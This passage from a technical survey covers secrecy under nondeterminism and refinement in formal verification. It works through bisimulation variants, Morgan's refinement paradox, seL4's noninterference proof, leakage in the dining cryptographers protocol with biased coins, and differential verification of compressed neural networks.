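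Suppose instead that the scheduler picks one of the three receivers uniformly at random. If the secret is a, both Always-a and Echo print a, so the program prints a with probability 2/3. The same holds for b. An observer who takes the printed letter as a guess is right two times out of three, compared with one in two for a blind guess. If both secrets are equally likely, the leak in bits is

1 − H(1/3) ≈ 1 − 0.918 ≈ 0.08, where H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p).

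That is a small part of a one-bit secret, but the leak grows with repeated runs. If the program runs 25 times with the same secret and a fresh random choice each time, the letter it prints most often is the secret with a probability of about 96%.

More generally, if the scheduler picks Echo with probability q regardless of the secret, the probability that the program prints a is exactly q higher when the secret is a than when it isn't. A scheduler that ignores the secret therefore prevents the leak only if it never picks Echo.

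Probabilistic bisimulation would detect this leak if the model included the probabilities, because after the first step S(a) is about to print a with probability 2/3, while S(b) is about to print a with probability 1/3. But designers often leave a choice open because they do not yet know how the implementation will make it.

Alvim and colleagues distinguish two readings of an open choice. On the helpful or "angelic" reading, the analyst relies on the scheduler to protect the secret. On the hostile or "demonic" reading, the system must be secure however the scheduler settles the choice. They argue that equivalence-based definitions of secrecy use the angelic reading, whereas specifications of concurrent systems normally use the demonic one. An implementation of such a specification counts as correct if everything it does is allowed, even if it doesn't keep every alternative available.

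If Echo is removed from the example, neither remaining receiver's output depends on the secret. But a scheduler with access to the secret can still reveal it by choosing Always-a when the secret is a and Always-b when it is b. Nearly every protocol would be insecure against such a scheduler, so a workable definition has to limit the information a scheduler can use.

A system can also pass the test and leak its secret without printing it. *Bisimulation for demonic schedulers* (Chatzikokolakis, Norman and Parker) describes an agent that broadcasts a secret message to two receivers, A and B, each of which sends back an acknowledgement containing its name. The systems for two different messages are bisimilar because in both systems the acknowledgements can arrive in either order. But if the time a receiver needs depends on the message, the order of the acknowledgements can reveal which message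 the agent sent.

### The refinement paradox

Settling a choice that a specification leaves open is a form of refinement, because it keeps only some of the specification's behaviours. Morgan's *The Shadow Knows* gives a short example of how this can destroy secrecy. A program has a visible variable v and a hidden variable h, both with values in a set T. The specification is "choose v from T", which reveals nothing about h. One permitted implementation is "set v to h". It always gives v a value from T, as the specification requires, but it publishes the hidden value. This is known as the refinement paradox.

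Alur, Černý and Zdancewic show the same effect in a transition system in *Preserving Secrecy under Refinement*. They call a property secret if every run looks the same to the observer as some other run in which the property has the opposite truth value. In their example, the specification has two steps with the same label, one leading to a state where the property holds and the other to a state where it does not. An observer who sees the label cannot tell whether the property holds. The implementation keeps only the second step. All its traces are traces of the specification, so it is an ordinary refinement, but the observer now knows that the property is false.

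Refinement preserves requirements that apply to each run separately, such as "the program never prints an error". If every run of the specification meets such a requirement, so does every run that the implementation keeps. But secrecy depends on other runs that could have produced the same observation, so removing those runs can reveal the secret even if the remaining ones do not change. In the three-receiver program, an implementation that always uses Echo refines the original and prints the secret every time.

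The paradox does not arise when analysts use bisimilarity to compare a protocol with its specification, as in Abadi and Gordon's authenticity property. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues explain that a refinement of the protocol is then also a refinement of the specification, which is usually enough to guarantee the property.

### Learned policies

A learned policy is a trained function that selects a component's next action based on what the component has observed so far. A policy that settles a choice left open by a specification is a refinement of that specification. This is an inference from the definition of refinement, which restricts what an implementation may do but not how it chooses among the permitted actions.

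Suppose a service may send each user's request to any of three servers, and an outsider can see which server replies. Engineers train a policy to minimise response time. The policy selects only permitted servers, so the trained system refines the specification. But if the policy learns to send long medical questions to one particular server, the outsider learns something about a request by seeing which server answers it. A proof does not rule out this leak if it assumed that any of the three servers could answer any request.

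Training may encourage such a leak, because a policy that uses more information about the request can often respond faster. Retraining can also introduce a leak into a system that had none, even if the specification stays the same. Removing the confidential data from the policy's inputs helps, but it is not enough if one of the options itself reveals that data, as Echo does.

### Choices that the surroundings control

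Bisimilarity protects against some hostile schedulers. Bisimilar systems stay bisimilar in any surroundings, and the surroundings can act as a scheduler by restricting which actions are possible. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues point out that bisimilarity therefore protects against every scheduler that an analyst could write as part of the surroundings.

The three-receiver example shows how much this covers. Suppose the surroundings select the receiver by pressing one of three buttons, x for Always-a, y for Always-b and z for Echo. The two systems become

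- S(a): x.a + y.b + z.a
- S(b): x.a + y.b + z.b

These are not bisimilar, because after z one prints a and the other prints b. Ordinary bisimilarity fails to detect the leak in the original version only because the choice of receiver is internal, so the environment cannot influence it.

An analyst could therefore make internal choices visible before the comparison. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues see three difficulties with this. It is hard to do in a large protocol with a lot of internal communication. Any choice that stays internal still gets the helpful reading. And the analyst cannot give the scheduler information without also showing it to the observer, so this method cannot handle a scheduler that has access to a secret but cannot pass it on.

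The helpful reading is also easier to defend if the observer knows little about the implementation. Alvim and colleagues note that the usual definitions assume that every alternative stays possible in the implementation, or at least that the adversary believes so. Someone who knows only the three-receiver program's specification and sees it print the letter *a* once cannot be sure that the secret is *a*. That uncertainty gives little protection against someone who can run a copy of the program with known secrets and count the letters it prints.

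### The same scheduler on both sides

Chatzikokolakis and colleagues reject an obvious repair, replacing "there is a matching step" with "every step matches", as too strict because some processes would not be related to themselves. For example, τ.a + τ.b can move to a state that offers only a or to one that offers only b, and these two states do not match.

Their alternative, demonic bisimulation, compares the two systems under the same scheduler. If one system takes a step under some scheduler, the other must take an equally labelled step under that scheduler, and the resulting states must again be related. To define "the same scheduler" for two different systems, they attach a label to each part of a process that can act. A scheduler is then a small program that selects labels and can test which ones are present. If Echo has the same label in S(a) and S(b), a scheduler that selects Echo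 makes S(a) print a and S(b) print b, so the program fails the test.

The labels also determine the information available to the scheduler. If two alternatives have the same label, its later choices cannot depend on which one occurred. In the broadcast example, the systems for the two messages pass if they have the same labels, because any scheduler then produces the acknowledgements in the same order in both. An analyst who suspects that the message affects the timing can give the two messages different labels, and the systems then fail. The result is therefore reliable only if the analyst correctly judges what can influence the scheduler.

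Chatzikokolakis and colleagues proved that two processes are demonically bisimilar exactly when they stay bisimilar after any finite scheduler refines both. This deals with the refinement paradox as long as the implementation makes its choices the same way for both secrets. Their algorithm for finite systems treats the labels as part of the actions, and also requires related states to have the same labels available if they can still move. Its running time grows as n²·m for n states and m steps, or about ten billion operations for a thousand states and ten thousand steps. When they applied a prototype to an anonymity protocol, the state space became too large beyond a very small number of participants.

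Demonic bisimulation is suited to comparing one program under two secrets, because the two versions have the same structure. It is much less suited to comparing a program with a redesigned replacement, because their labels may have no natural correspondence.

Alvim and colleagues combine the helpful and hostile readings by splitting the scheduler into two parts. A global scheduler decides which component acts next, or which two components communicate, and may be working with the attacker. Local schedulers settle the choices inside each component and may help to protect the secret. Both kinds must be admissible, which limits the information they can use:

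- The global scheduler's choices may depend on the visible actions so far, on which components acted and on which could have acted, but not on secret actions.
- A local scheduler's choices may depend only on the history of its own component.

Alvim and colleagues' safe bisimulation requires the two systems to match each other's steps under the same admissible global scheduler, but leaves local choices free. The three-receiver program fails because the global scheduler can make the sender communicate with Echo in both systems. The program also fails their safe version of trace equivalence, which records which component takes each step.

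They proved that either safe relation guarantees the absence of leaks, meaning that for every admissible global scheduler and every visible trace, the set of probabilities the trace can have under the different local schedulers is the same for both secrets. Unlike safe trace equivalence, safe bisimilarity is also a congruence, so it still allows reasoning about components separately.

This approach also has drawbacks. The comparison tracks which component acts, even in internal steps, so Alvim and colleagues define no weak version that would ignore those steps. Two systems with different numbers of active components can never be safely bisimilar, even if they look identical from outside.

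The result also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary between components. Suppose a single receiver chooses internally whether to print a, print b or print the secret. The choice is now local, so the definition lets S(a) and S(b) match each other's steps freely, and the program passes again. Alvim and colleagues justify treating local choices as helpful by noting that a component can be a program on one machine, where its behaviour is predictable and controllable. That is harder to claim for a learned policy, so an analyst using their method would do better to model the policy's choices as global.

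### Refinement that preserves secrecy

Another approach keeps the open choices in the specification but restricts how an implementation may settle them. Morgan does this by tracking a third variable, the shadow H, which is the set of values h could still have, given what the observer has seen. An implementation is acceptable only if, for each of its outcomes, the specification has an outcome with the same v and h and a shadow that is no larger, so the observer learns no more than the specification allows.

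For example, suppose h is 0 or 1 and the observer does not know which. After "choose v from {0, 1}", the shadow is still {0, 1}. After "set v to h", the shadow contains only the actual value of h, so Morgan's rule rejects this implementation. Morgan assumes the observer remembers everything, so setting v to h and then overwriting v with 0 also counts as a leak.

Refinements that involve only visible variables remain valid under Morgan's rule, so programmers can keep using them without checking the rest of the program for secrets. But his version covers only sequential programs without loops, with a single observer and no probabilities. It also proves only that an implementation reveals no more than its specification, which may itself reveal a lot.

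For transition systems, Alur and colleagues require that every run of the implementation look the same to the observer as some run of the specification from which the observer could already infer at least as much. An analyst can prove this by showing two things:

1. Every trace of the implementation is a trace of the specification.
2. The implementation can simulate the specification, with the confidential properties holding in the same places.

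The second condition ensures that the implementation keeps the alternatives that protect the secret. Bisimilar systems meet both conditions if the bisimulation also respects the confidential properties. Existing tools can check for simulation. This is useful because Alur and colleagues also proved that the μ-calculus, a logic that covers what standard model checkers can express, cannot express secrecy in general. The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a secure implementation can fail the test.

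Whether two programs are equivalent depends on what the observer can see, as Alur and colleagues illustrate with the game Battleship. One program stores the board as an array and another stores it as a list of rows. Both give the same answer when a player asks about a square, so they are equivalent if the observer cannot count internal steps. But the list version answers after four internal steps if the row is empty and after five if it is not. An opponent who can count the steps learns from a single "no" after four steps that the whole row is empty.

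Both methods also cover only what is possible, not how likely it is. A scheduler that uses Echo 98% of the time and each of the other receivers 1% of the time keeps every alternative available, so an observer who sees the letter a cannot rule out that the secret is b. But the printed letter is the secret 99% of the time, which leaks about 0.92 bits if both secrets are equally likely.

### Requiring a deterministic public view

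Morgan contrasts his approach with the stricter one of Bill Roscoe and others, who require the public view of the system to be deterministic. An implementation then has no publicly visible choice left to make, so it cannot make one that reveals the secret. Lazy security, the property from CSP that Focardi and Gorrieri considered too strict, is a condition of this kind.

The three-receiver program fails immediately because it may print either letter. But "choose v from T" also fails, although Morgan's method accepts it as a specification because many of its implementations are harmless. Roscoe's condition requires the designer to say in advance how the program will choose v.

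For a learned policy, this means that public information must determine everything the public can see of its choices. In the server example, a fixed rotation through the servers would qualify if the order of requests is public, but a policy that reads the requests generally would not. A language model used as the policy would need reproducible inference, in which the same input always gives the same output, but that is not enough, because the output can still depend on a secret in the input.

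### How the seL4 proof handles open choices

The developers of seL4 applied a similar condition to a real operating system. seL4 is a microkernel, a small operating-system core that controls memory, communication and access rights. In 2009, they completed a proof that its C code refines an abstract specification. Murray and Sewell acknowledge in *Above and beyond* that this did not settle whether the specification itself was secure. Because of the refinement paradox, even a proof that the specification was secure would not necessarily have carried over to the code.

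Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels*, therefore chose a security property that refinement preserves. They divide the system into domains, and a policy states which domains may send information to which others. To check confidentiality for a domain d, they take any two reachable states that

- look the same to d,
- agree on the state of the scheduler, and
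- agree on the state of the domain that is acting, if the policy allows it to send information to d.

After the same action, every possible next state of one must look the same to d as every possible next state of the other. Refinement can only remove possible next states, so this condition still holds afterwards. If the condition required only that some matching state exist, it might fail after refinement, because that state could be removed.

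The condition also applies when the two starting states are identical, so all possible next states of a single state must look the same to every domain. The kernel's specification may therefore leave a choice open only if no domain can see the outcome. This is the strict "every step matches" rule that Chatzikokolakis and colleagues rejected for comparing processes in general. Murray and colleagues accept its strictness because it lets them prove security for the specification and then transfer the result to the C code. They estimate that reasoning about the specification takes about a tenth of the effort of reasoning about the code.

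The team proved confidentiality for 98% of the functions in the abstract specification in under 15 person-months. The rest were nondeterministic functions whose unspecified choices represented confidential information, so the team had to replace them with more concrete versions, which made the specification more detailed.

A kernel that runs a public program only when a confidential one is idle reveals what the confidential program is doing. The proof therefore treats the scheduler as a domain that can send information to every other domain but receive it from none. To meet this requirement, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4*, added a scheduler that switches between partitions, the isolated parts of the system, in a fixed order and at fixed lengths of time. Priorities affect only which program runs within a partition.

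Interrupts, which devices use to signal the kernel, are another source of open choices. The model represents their arrival as an infinite stream of values that exists from the start, and the theorem holds for every stream. Every partition is allowed to observe when timer interrupts arrive, and the system must disable all other interrupts. The comparison therefore holds the timer interrupts fixed while the secrets vary, much as demonic bisimulation holds the scheduler fixed.

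The 2013 theorem covers all 8,830 lines of the kernel's C code. It assumes that all user programs are malicious, work together, and know the code and configuration of the whole system. Under the theorem's assumptions, no partition can learn the contents of another except as the policy allows. Partitions may learn how many steps the others have taken, since the schedule is fixed.

The theorem also assumes that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are correct, and that the system runs on a single processor. Devices may not access memory directly, and their drivers must poll them instead of waiting for interrupts. Partitions may not exchange messages synchronously, because this would send information back to the sender. They also may not destroy a communication channel between them, because both sides could notice.

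The theorem also doesn't cover timing channels. For example, the 2013 kernel switched off interrupts while it handled a system call, though it checked for them at certain points in long calls. A partition that made a call just before its time slice ended could therefore overrun the slice, and the next partition could detect the delay. Murray and colleagues suggest refusing kernel services near the end of each slice, based on a proven upper limit on how long a call can take. They left this out of the 2013 version because the right balance between speed and leakage depends on where the system is used.

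## Anonymous announcements made with unfair coins

The seL4 proof shows that secrets are protected by leaving no visible outcome to chance. Some protocols instead hide a secret behind random choices, so their security depends on the exact probabilities of those choices. The best-known example is in *The Dining Cryptographers Problem* (Chaum, 1988).

Three cryptographers, A, B and C, learn at dinner that someone is paying their bill anonymously. The payer is either one of them or the US National Security Agency (NSA). They want to find out whether the NSA is paying, without identifying the payer if it is one of them.

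1. Each pair of neighbours tosses a fair coin that only those two can see.
2. Each cryptographer says aloud whether the two coins they can see are the same or different.
3. If one of them is paying, that person says the opposite of what they see.

If nobody lies, the number of people who say "different" is even, because each coin counts towards two announcements. One lie makes it odd, so an odd number means that a cryptographer is paying, and an even number means the NSA is.

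Suppose B is not paying and wants to know whether A or C is. B sees two heads, A says "different" and C says "same". If the hidden coin between A and C shows heads, A lied. If it shows tails, C lied. The hidden coin is fair, so both are equally likely and B learns nothing. (The order of the announcements must not depend on the payer either, or a scheduler could give the payer away.)

According to *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011), the dining cryptographers protocol is one of the few that can assure strong anonymity, meaning that the announcements do not change an observer's beliefs about who paid. The observer may still have a good guess. In an example from *Anonymity and Information Hiding in Multiagent Systems*, one of the three cryptographers is known to be generous, so an observer who learns that a cryptographer paid should assign a probability of 0.8 to the generous one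 and 0.1 to each of the others. The protocol is anonymous if those probabilities stay the same after the announcements.

### Probabilistic bisimulation

In 1991, Kim Larsen and Arne Skou adapted bisimulation to systems with probabilities. Write P(s, a, C) for the total probability that action a leads from state s into the set of states C. An equivalence relation R is a probabilistic bisimulation if, whenever R relates s and t,

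P(s, a, C) = P(t, a, C) for every action a and every equivalence class C of R.

The definition compares the total probability of moving into each class of equivalent states, not the probability of moving to each single state. A state that moves to two equivalent states with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2 can therefore match a state that moves to just one of them with probability 0.5.

This definition can be applied to the protocol by modelling it with one starting state for each possible payer. A single hidden step tosses all three coins, giving eight possible outcomes, and the announcements follow. Two states are in the same class if they lead to the same announcements. With fair coins, each outcome has probability 1/8, and two outcomes produce each of the four possible sets of announcements, so every starting state reaches each of the four classes with probability 1/4. The three starting states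 are therefore bisimilar, and the announcements have the same distribution whoever pays.

### Coins that land heads 60% of the time

Now suppose each coin lands heads with probability 0.6. Two probabilities are enough to work out the rest:

- All three coins agree with probability 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 0.216 + 0.064 = 0.28.
- One particular coin differs from the other two with probability 0.6·0.4² + 0.4·0.6² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24.

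When A pays, only A says "different" if all the coins agree. If the coin between A and B is the odd one out, A and B both see a difference, but A lies, so only B says "different". Likewise, only C says it if the odd coin is between A and C, and all three say it if the odd coin is between B and C.

| Who says "different" | A pays | B pays | C pays | Any payer, fair coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
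| B alone | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| C alone | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| All three | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

An outside observer who considers the three equally likely to be paying starts with a probability of 33.3% for each. If A alone says "different", the probability that A is paying rises to 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.24 + 0.24), or 36.8%. If all three say "different", the probabilities stay at 33.3%.

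The total variation distance between two such columns is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their rows. For A and B it is ½(0.04 + 0.04) = 0.04. An observer who knows that either A or B is paying, with equal probability, can guess right with probability (1 + 0.04)/2, or 52%.

For coins that land heads with probability ½ + ε, the same calculation gives a distance of 4ε² for outsiders, so halving the bias cuts their distance to a quarter. The distance for B is 0.2, five times the outsider's, because B sees two of the coins and knows that the hidden one lands heads 60% of the time. In the earlier example, B would conclude that there is a 60% probability that A is paying.

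If only one of the three coins is unfair, every entry in the table goes back to 0.25 and the outsider learns nothing, but the one diner who cannot see that coin still learns something.

### How a small difference accumulates

Chaum's cryptographers also use the protocol to send anonymous messages. They repeat it once per bit, and the sender lies in each round where the bit is 1. The same person may therefore act as the payer hundreds of times in a row.

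Suppose A pays in every round and the coins are tossed afresh each time. Whenever A alone says "different", the odds on A against B rise by a factor of 0.28/0.24 = 7/6. Whenever B alone says it, they fall by the same factor, and in all other rounds they do not change. Logarithms turn these factors into amounts that add up, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The expected evidence per round is

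0.28·ln(7/6) − 0.24·ln(7/6) = 0.04 × 0.154 ≈ 0.006 nats.

Odds of 20 to 1 require ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats of evidence, which is the expected total after roughly 490 rounds. If half the bits of a message are ones, this corresponds to about 120 characters at eight bits per character. B gets 0.2·ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.08 nats per round about whether A or C is the sender, so B needs only about 37 rounds.

If all three coins have the same bias, the outsider doesn't need to know what it is. The outsider can count how often each person says "different" alone and pick the person with the highest count. But 490 is an average, and at that point B's count is still higher than A's about one time in ten.

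An analyst who knows only that the total variation distance for one round is 0.04 can still bound what many rounds reveal, because the distance after n independent rounds is at most n × 0.04. For two or more rounds, Pinsker's inequality gives a tighter bound of √(D/2), where D is the total expected evidence in nats.

| Rounds | Limit n × 0.04 | Limit √(D/2) | Actual distance, approx. | Right guesses between A and B |
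|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 57% |
| 100 | none | 0.56 | 0.42 | 71% |
| 490 | none | none | 0.78 | 89% |

"None" means that the formula gives a value above 1, which no distance can exceed.

### Exact verdicts on estimated probabilities

Probabilistic bisimilarity gives a yes-or-no answer. The answer is "not equivalent" for coins at 0.6 and also for coins at 0.51, although at 0.51 an outsider needs about 4.7 million rounds to reach odds of 20 to 1 and a diner needs about 3,700.

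Any probability estimated from data will almost certainly lead to this verdict. A perfectly fair coin tossed 10,000 times has only about a 0.8% chance of landing heads exactly 5,000 times. Otherwise the estimate differs from ½, usually only slightly, and a model built on it fails the exact test. The 10,000 tosses can support a claim that the bias is at most about 0.01, and hence a limit on what an observer learns in a given number of rounds.

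No such limit holds if the protocol runs forever. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) compares endless tosses of a fair coin with endless tosses of a slightly biased one, using a bisimulation metric, a distance from 0 to 1 that is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar. The distance is 0 when there is no bias but 1 for any bias, however small. If tails adds a point and heads subtracts one, the fair coin's total keeps swinging between ever higher and ever lower values, while the total of a coin that favours tails eventually grows without bound.

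Fatmi and colleagues also give a condition under which bisimilar states stay close when the probabilities are slightly wrong. It must be possible to run the two systems side by side, with their random choices matched, so that they end up in the same state with probability 1. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) proves that this condition is also necessary, and gives a polynomial-time test that covers states that are not bisimilar as well.

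A single round of Chaum's protocol meets the condition if the model's state no longer records the payer after the round, because all runs then end in the same state. An endless series of rounds with the same payer does not meet it, because the state always records who is paying.

For some models, the stricter condition leaves many more states. Crowds, for example, is a protocol that hides the sender of a message by passing it through randomly chosen members of a group. Merging bisimilar states reduced one version of a Crowds model from 1,198 states to 41, but merging only the robustly bisimilar ones left 505. An analyst who uses the 41-state version with estimated probabilities may be merging states that behave very differently in the long run.

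### Any number of participants

Chaum proved by hand that his protocol works for any number of participants. Suppose m people share fair coins in pairs, and the pairs link everyone in the group, directly or through others. Then every set of announcements with the right parity (odd or even) has probability 2^(1−m), no matter who lied. For three people that is 1/4, as in the table.

A tool that computes bisimilarity normally handles one group size at a time. *Probabilistic Bisimulation for Parameterized Anonymity and Uniformity Verification* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) automates the proof of bisimilarity for all sizes at once. In its version of the protocol, n participants, one of whom is the observer, sit in a ring, each with a secret bit. The announcements reveal only the parity of the bits, meaning whether the number of ones is odd or even. The claim is that two starting states are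 bisimilar if they have the same parity and the same bit for the observer.

Each state is a string with one symbol per participant, so a relation between states is a set of pairs of strings. A finite automaton can represent this relation by reading the two strings of a pair in parallel and accepting the pair if the states are related. Because the automaton can read strings of any length, a single automaton can describe the relation for every group size.

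Hong and colleagues proved that a program can always decide whether such an automaton represents a probabilistic bisimulation, provided that an automaton can also describe the system's steps and that all probabilities are multiples of a common unit. Finding the right automaton is harder, and no algorithm can do it in every case. They use a learning algorithm that builds candidates from examples:

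1. The algorithm picks pairs of states and asks whether they are bisimilar. Each pair belongs to a group of fixed size, so a standard tool can answer.
2. From the answers it builds a candidate automaton.
3. A logic solver checks whether the candidate is a bisimulation that relates all the required starting states.
4. If the check fails, the solver returns a pair of states that shows why, and the algorithm uses that pair to improve the candidate.

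If the procedure stops, its answer is correct. It always stops if an automaton can represent the largest bisimulation, but otherwise it may run forever.

To prove anonymity, Hong and colleagues compared the protocol with a reference system whose announcements are uniformly random among those consistent with what the observer already knows. They showed that any set of traces has the same probability from two bisimilar states, even if the observer intervenes, as long as the interventions depend only on what the observer has seen. Their prototype found proofs for four anonymity examples on a laptop.

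| Protocol | States in the proof automaton | Transitions | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dining cryptographers, one-bit secrets | 13 | 832 | 5 s |
| Dining cryptographers, secrets of any length | 16 | 1,024 | 20 s |
| Crowds | 20 | 1,280 | 4 s |
| Grades, which adds up secret numbers | 25 | 1,600 | 27 s |

The tool's running time depends heavily on the size of the proof. In a stress test on a three-dimensional random walk, the automaton had 200 states and the tool took 71 minutes.

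The dining cryptographers proof assumes fair coins and a single observer. In a ring, each person shares one coin with each neighbour, so the two neighbours can work out that person's secret bit by pooling what they know. Chaum's remedy is for every pair of people to share a coin. Then only a coalition of all the others can expose someone, and no protocol can prevent that.

Hong and colleagues suggest extending their method to equivalences that tolerate small deviations, because most practical cryptographic protocols are not perfectly secret.

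### Leakage in bits

Andrés (2011), in *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems*, goes further and says that anonymity protocols always leak some information in practice, so the useful question is how much. The usual unit is the bit. The uncertainty about a secret S is its entropy,

H(S) = −Σ p(s)·log₂ p(s),

which is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits for three equally likely payers. Write H(S|O) for the average uncertainty that remains after the observer sees the announcements O. The leakage is the difference, known as mutual information:

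I(S; O) = H(S) − H(S|O).

With coins biased to 0.6, one round leaks about 0.003 bits if all three possible payers are equally likely beforehand. The leakage depends on these prior probabilities, so analysts often quote its maximum over all of them, which is the channel capacity. In this example equal probabilities give the maximum, so the capacity is also about 0.003 bits. The total leakage over n rounds is at most n times the capacity.

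Jha (2009), in *Statistical Analysis of Privacy and Anonymity Guarantees in Randomized Security Protocol Implementations*, estimated the capacity with a black-box test, which uses only inputs and outputs. He ran the protocol with three, four and five cryptographers, varied the probability of heads from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and counted how often each secret led to each set of announcements. The estimates were close to those computed from a full model. They were zero for fair coins and rose to about the logarithm of the number of cryptographers when the coins always landed on the same side, because then only the payer says "different".

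Jha points out that this method, unlike a proof, gives no guarantee. It assumes that the source of randomness is as good in use as it was during the test, and a hostile program that breaks anonymity only in rare cases could pass the test. Counting also exaggerates small leaks. With three payers and four possible sets of announcements, 1,000 test runs with perfectly fair coins give an average estimate of about 0.004 bits, which is more than coins that land on one side with probability 0.6 actually leak in a round.

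### What the leaked information is worth

The number of bits a program leaks does not show which bits they are. Suppose a medical record has 1,000 independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and one of them records whether the patient has a certain disease. A program that reveals the diagnosis and a program that reveals the last bit of the file number both leak one bit of the 1,000.

Gain functions make the difference visible. A gain function g(w, s) states what the observer gains by taking action w when the secret is s. Before seeing anything, the observer picks the action with the best average gain. Afterwards, the observer can pick the best action for each observation o:

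- V(before) = max over w of Σₛ p(s)·g(w, s)
- V(after) = Σₒ max over w of Σₛ p(s)·p(o|s)·g(w, s)

The g-leakage is either the ratio of the two values or the difference between them. If the gain is 1 for naming the right payer and 0 otherwise, one round with coins at 0.6 raises the value from 0.333 to 0.36. If the gain is 1 for guessing the diagnosis correctly, the program that reveals the diagnosis raises the value from 0.5 to 1, while the program that reveals part of the file number leaves it at 0.5.

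The number of bits can be even more misleading for a rare disease. If one patient in a hundred has it, a program that reveals every patient's diagnosis leaks only about 0.08 bits per patient. The three-receiver program leaks about the same amount in one run with a random scheduler, but its observer still guesses wrong one time in three. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that limiting leaked bits need not limit harm when sender and receiver can reason strategically, because they can use whatever capacity remains to convey the most damaging fact.

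Total variation distance limits the observer's gain, but the limit grows in proportion to the stakes. If gains range from 0 to G and the distributions for any two secrets are at most 0.04 apart, one round raises the expected gain by at most 0.04·G, whatever the observer's goal. To turn that into a limit on harm, an analyst needs values for G and the number of rounds.

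## A compressed neural network compared with its original

Exact equivalence is too strict for neural networks, as it is for coins whose probabilities come from data. Engineers often compress a trained network before using it, which slightly changes almost every output. They can still try to prove that no output changes by more than a stated amount.

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights and constants.

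Quantization compresses a network by storing its numbers less precisely, for example in 16 bits instead of 32. Pruning removes weights or whole neurons that contribute little. Both help large networks run on devices with limited memory and power, such as the controllers in cars and robots.

Engineers usually check a compressed network by measuring its accuracy on test data. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, argue that this is not enough for safety-critical systems because an average can hide inputs on which the compressed network does much worse. Two networks that each classify 95% of the same images correctly may disagree on as many as 10% of them.

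### Two ways to be equivalent

Let f be the original network, g the compressed one and X a region of possible inputs.

- f and g are ε-equivalent on X if |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every input x in X. If there are several outputs, this must hold for each of them.
- f and g are top-1 equivalent on X if the same class gets the highest score from both networks for every x in X.

Both definitions compare only inputs and outputs. That is enough for feed-forward networks, which keep no memory between inputs and so have none of the later steps that bisimulation would match. Neither definition covers timing, although engineers prune networks partly to make them faster.

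ε-equivalence is not an equivalence relation, because errors can add up. If g is within 0.01 of f, and a further compressed network h is within 0.01 of g, then h may differ from f by as much as 0.02.

Neither definition implies the other. With ε = 0.02, scores of 0.51 and 0.49 can become 0.49 and 0.51, which changes the winner. Conversely, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 can become 0.6 and 0.4 without changing it. A lemma in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) shows that if no score changes by more than ε, the winner's lead changes by at most 2ε, so the same class wins wherever the original's lead is greater than 2ε.

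### Bounding the difference layer by layer

*ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) shows why subtracting one network's output range from the other's works badly as a way to prove ε-equivalence. Suppose one network computes 2.1x and the other 2x, for x between −1 and 1. Their ranges are [−2.1, 2.1] and [−2, 2], and subtracting these gives [−4.1, 4.1]. The actual difference is 0.1x, which stays within [−0.1, 0.1]. The subtraction allows for x = 1 in one network and x = −1 in the other, although both always receive the same input.

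Joining the two networks into one that outputs their difference does not make them easy to compare with existing tools. These tools have to approximate at each ReLU that may be on or off, and the approximations drop the fact that both networks receive the same input. Paulsen and colleagues gave two such tools a network joined to an identical copy of itself, so the difference was always zero. One tool could not prove this, and the other timed out after several hours.

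The paper's own method, differential verification, takes less than a second on this test. It pairs each neuron with its counterpart in the other network and bounds the difference between their values.

1. At the input, the difference is zero, because both networks receive the same x.
2. Suppose a neuron has the value y in the original and y′ in the compressed network, and its connection to the next layer has weight w in the original and w′ in the compressed network. The connection then contributes w′y′ − wy = w′(y′ − y) + (w′ − w)y to the difference. The first term passes on the earlier difference and the second adds the effect of the changed weight.
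3. At each ReLU, the method checks whether the neuron is always on, always off or possibly either in each network, and adjusts the bounds accordingly.
4. If the bounds at the output lie within ±ε, the proof is complete.
5. Otherwise, the method tries some specific inputs. If one of them violates the tolerance, the networks are not ε-equivalent. If none does, the method splits the input region in two and starts again on each part.

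In one example, input x₁ ranges from 4 to 6 and x₂ from 1 to 5, and compression rounds every weight to a whole number. One neuron's sum changes from 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂ to 2x₁ − 2x₂. The difference is 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂, which lies between 0.5 and 1.1. This neuron may be on or off depending on the inputs, so after the ReLU the difference lies between 0 and 1.1. Another neuron's sum changes from 1.1x₁ + x₂ to x₁ + x₂, a difference between −0.6 and −0.4. This neuron is always on for these inputs, so the ReLU leaves the difference unchanged. The method bounds the difference between the two networks' outputs to [−0.53, 6.81], while analysing the networks separately gives [−25.76, 22.93].

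Splitting helps because a neuron is more likely to be always on or always off in a smaller region. For ReLU(2.1x) and ReLU(2x) with x between −1 and 1, the difference method gives bounds of [−0.1, 0.1]. If it splits the region at zero, both neurons are off in one half and on in the other, and the bounds shrink to the exact range, [0, 0.1]. With several inputs, the method splits the one that appears to affect the difference between the networks most, which may not be the one that affects their outputs most.

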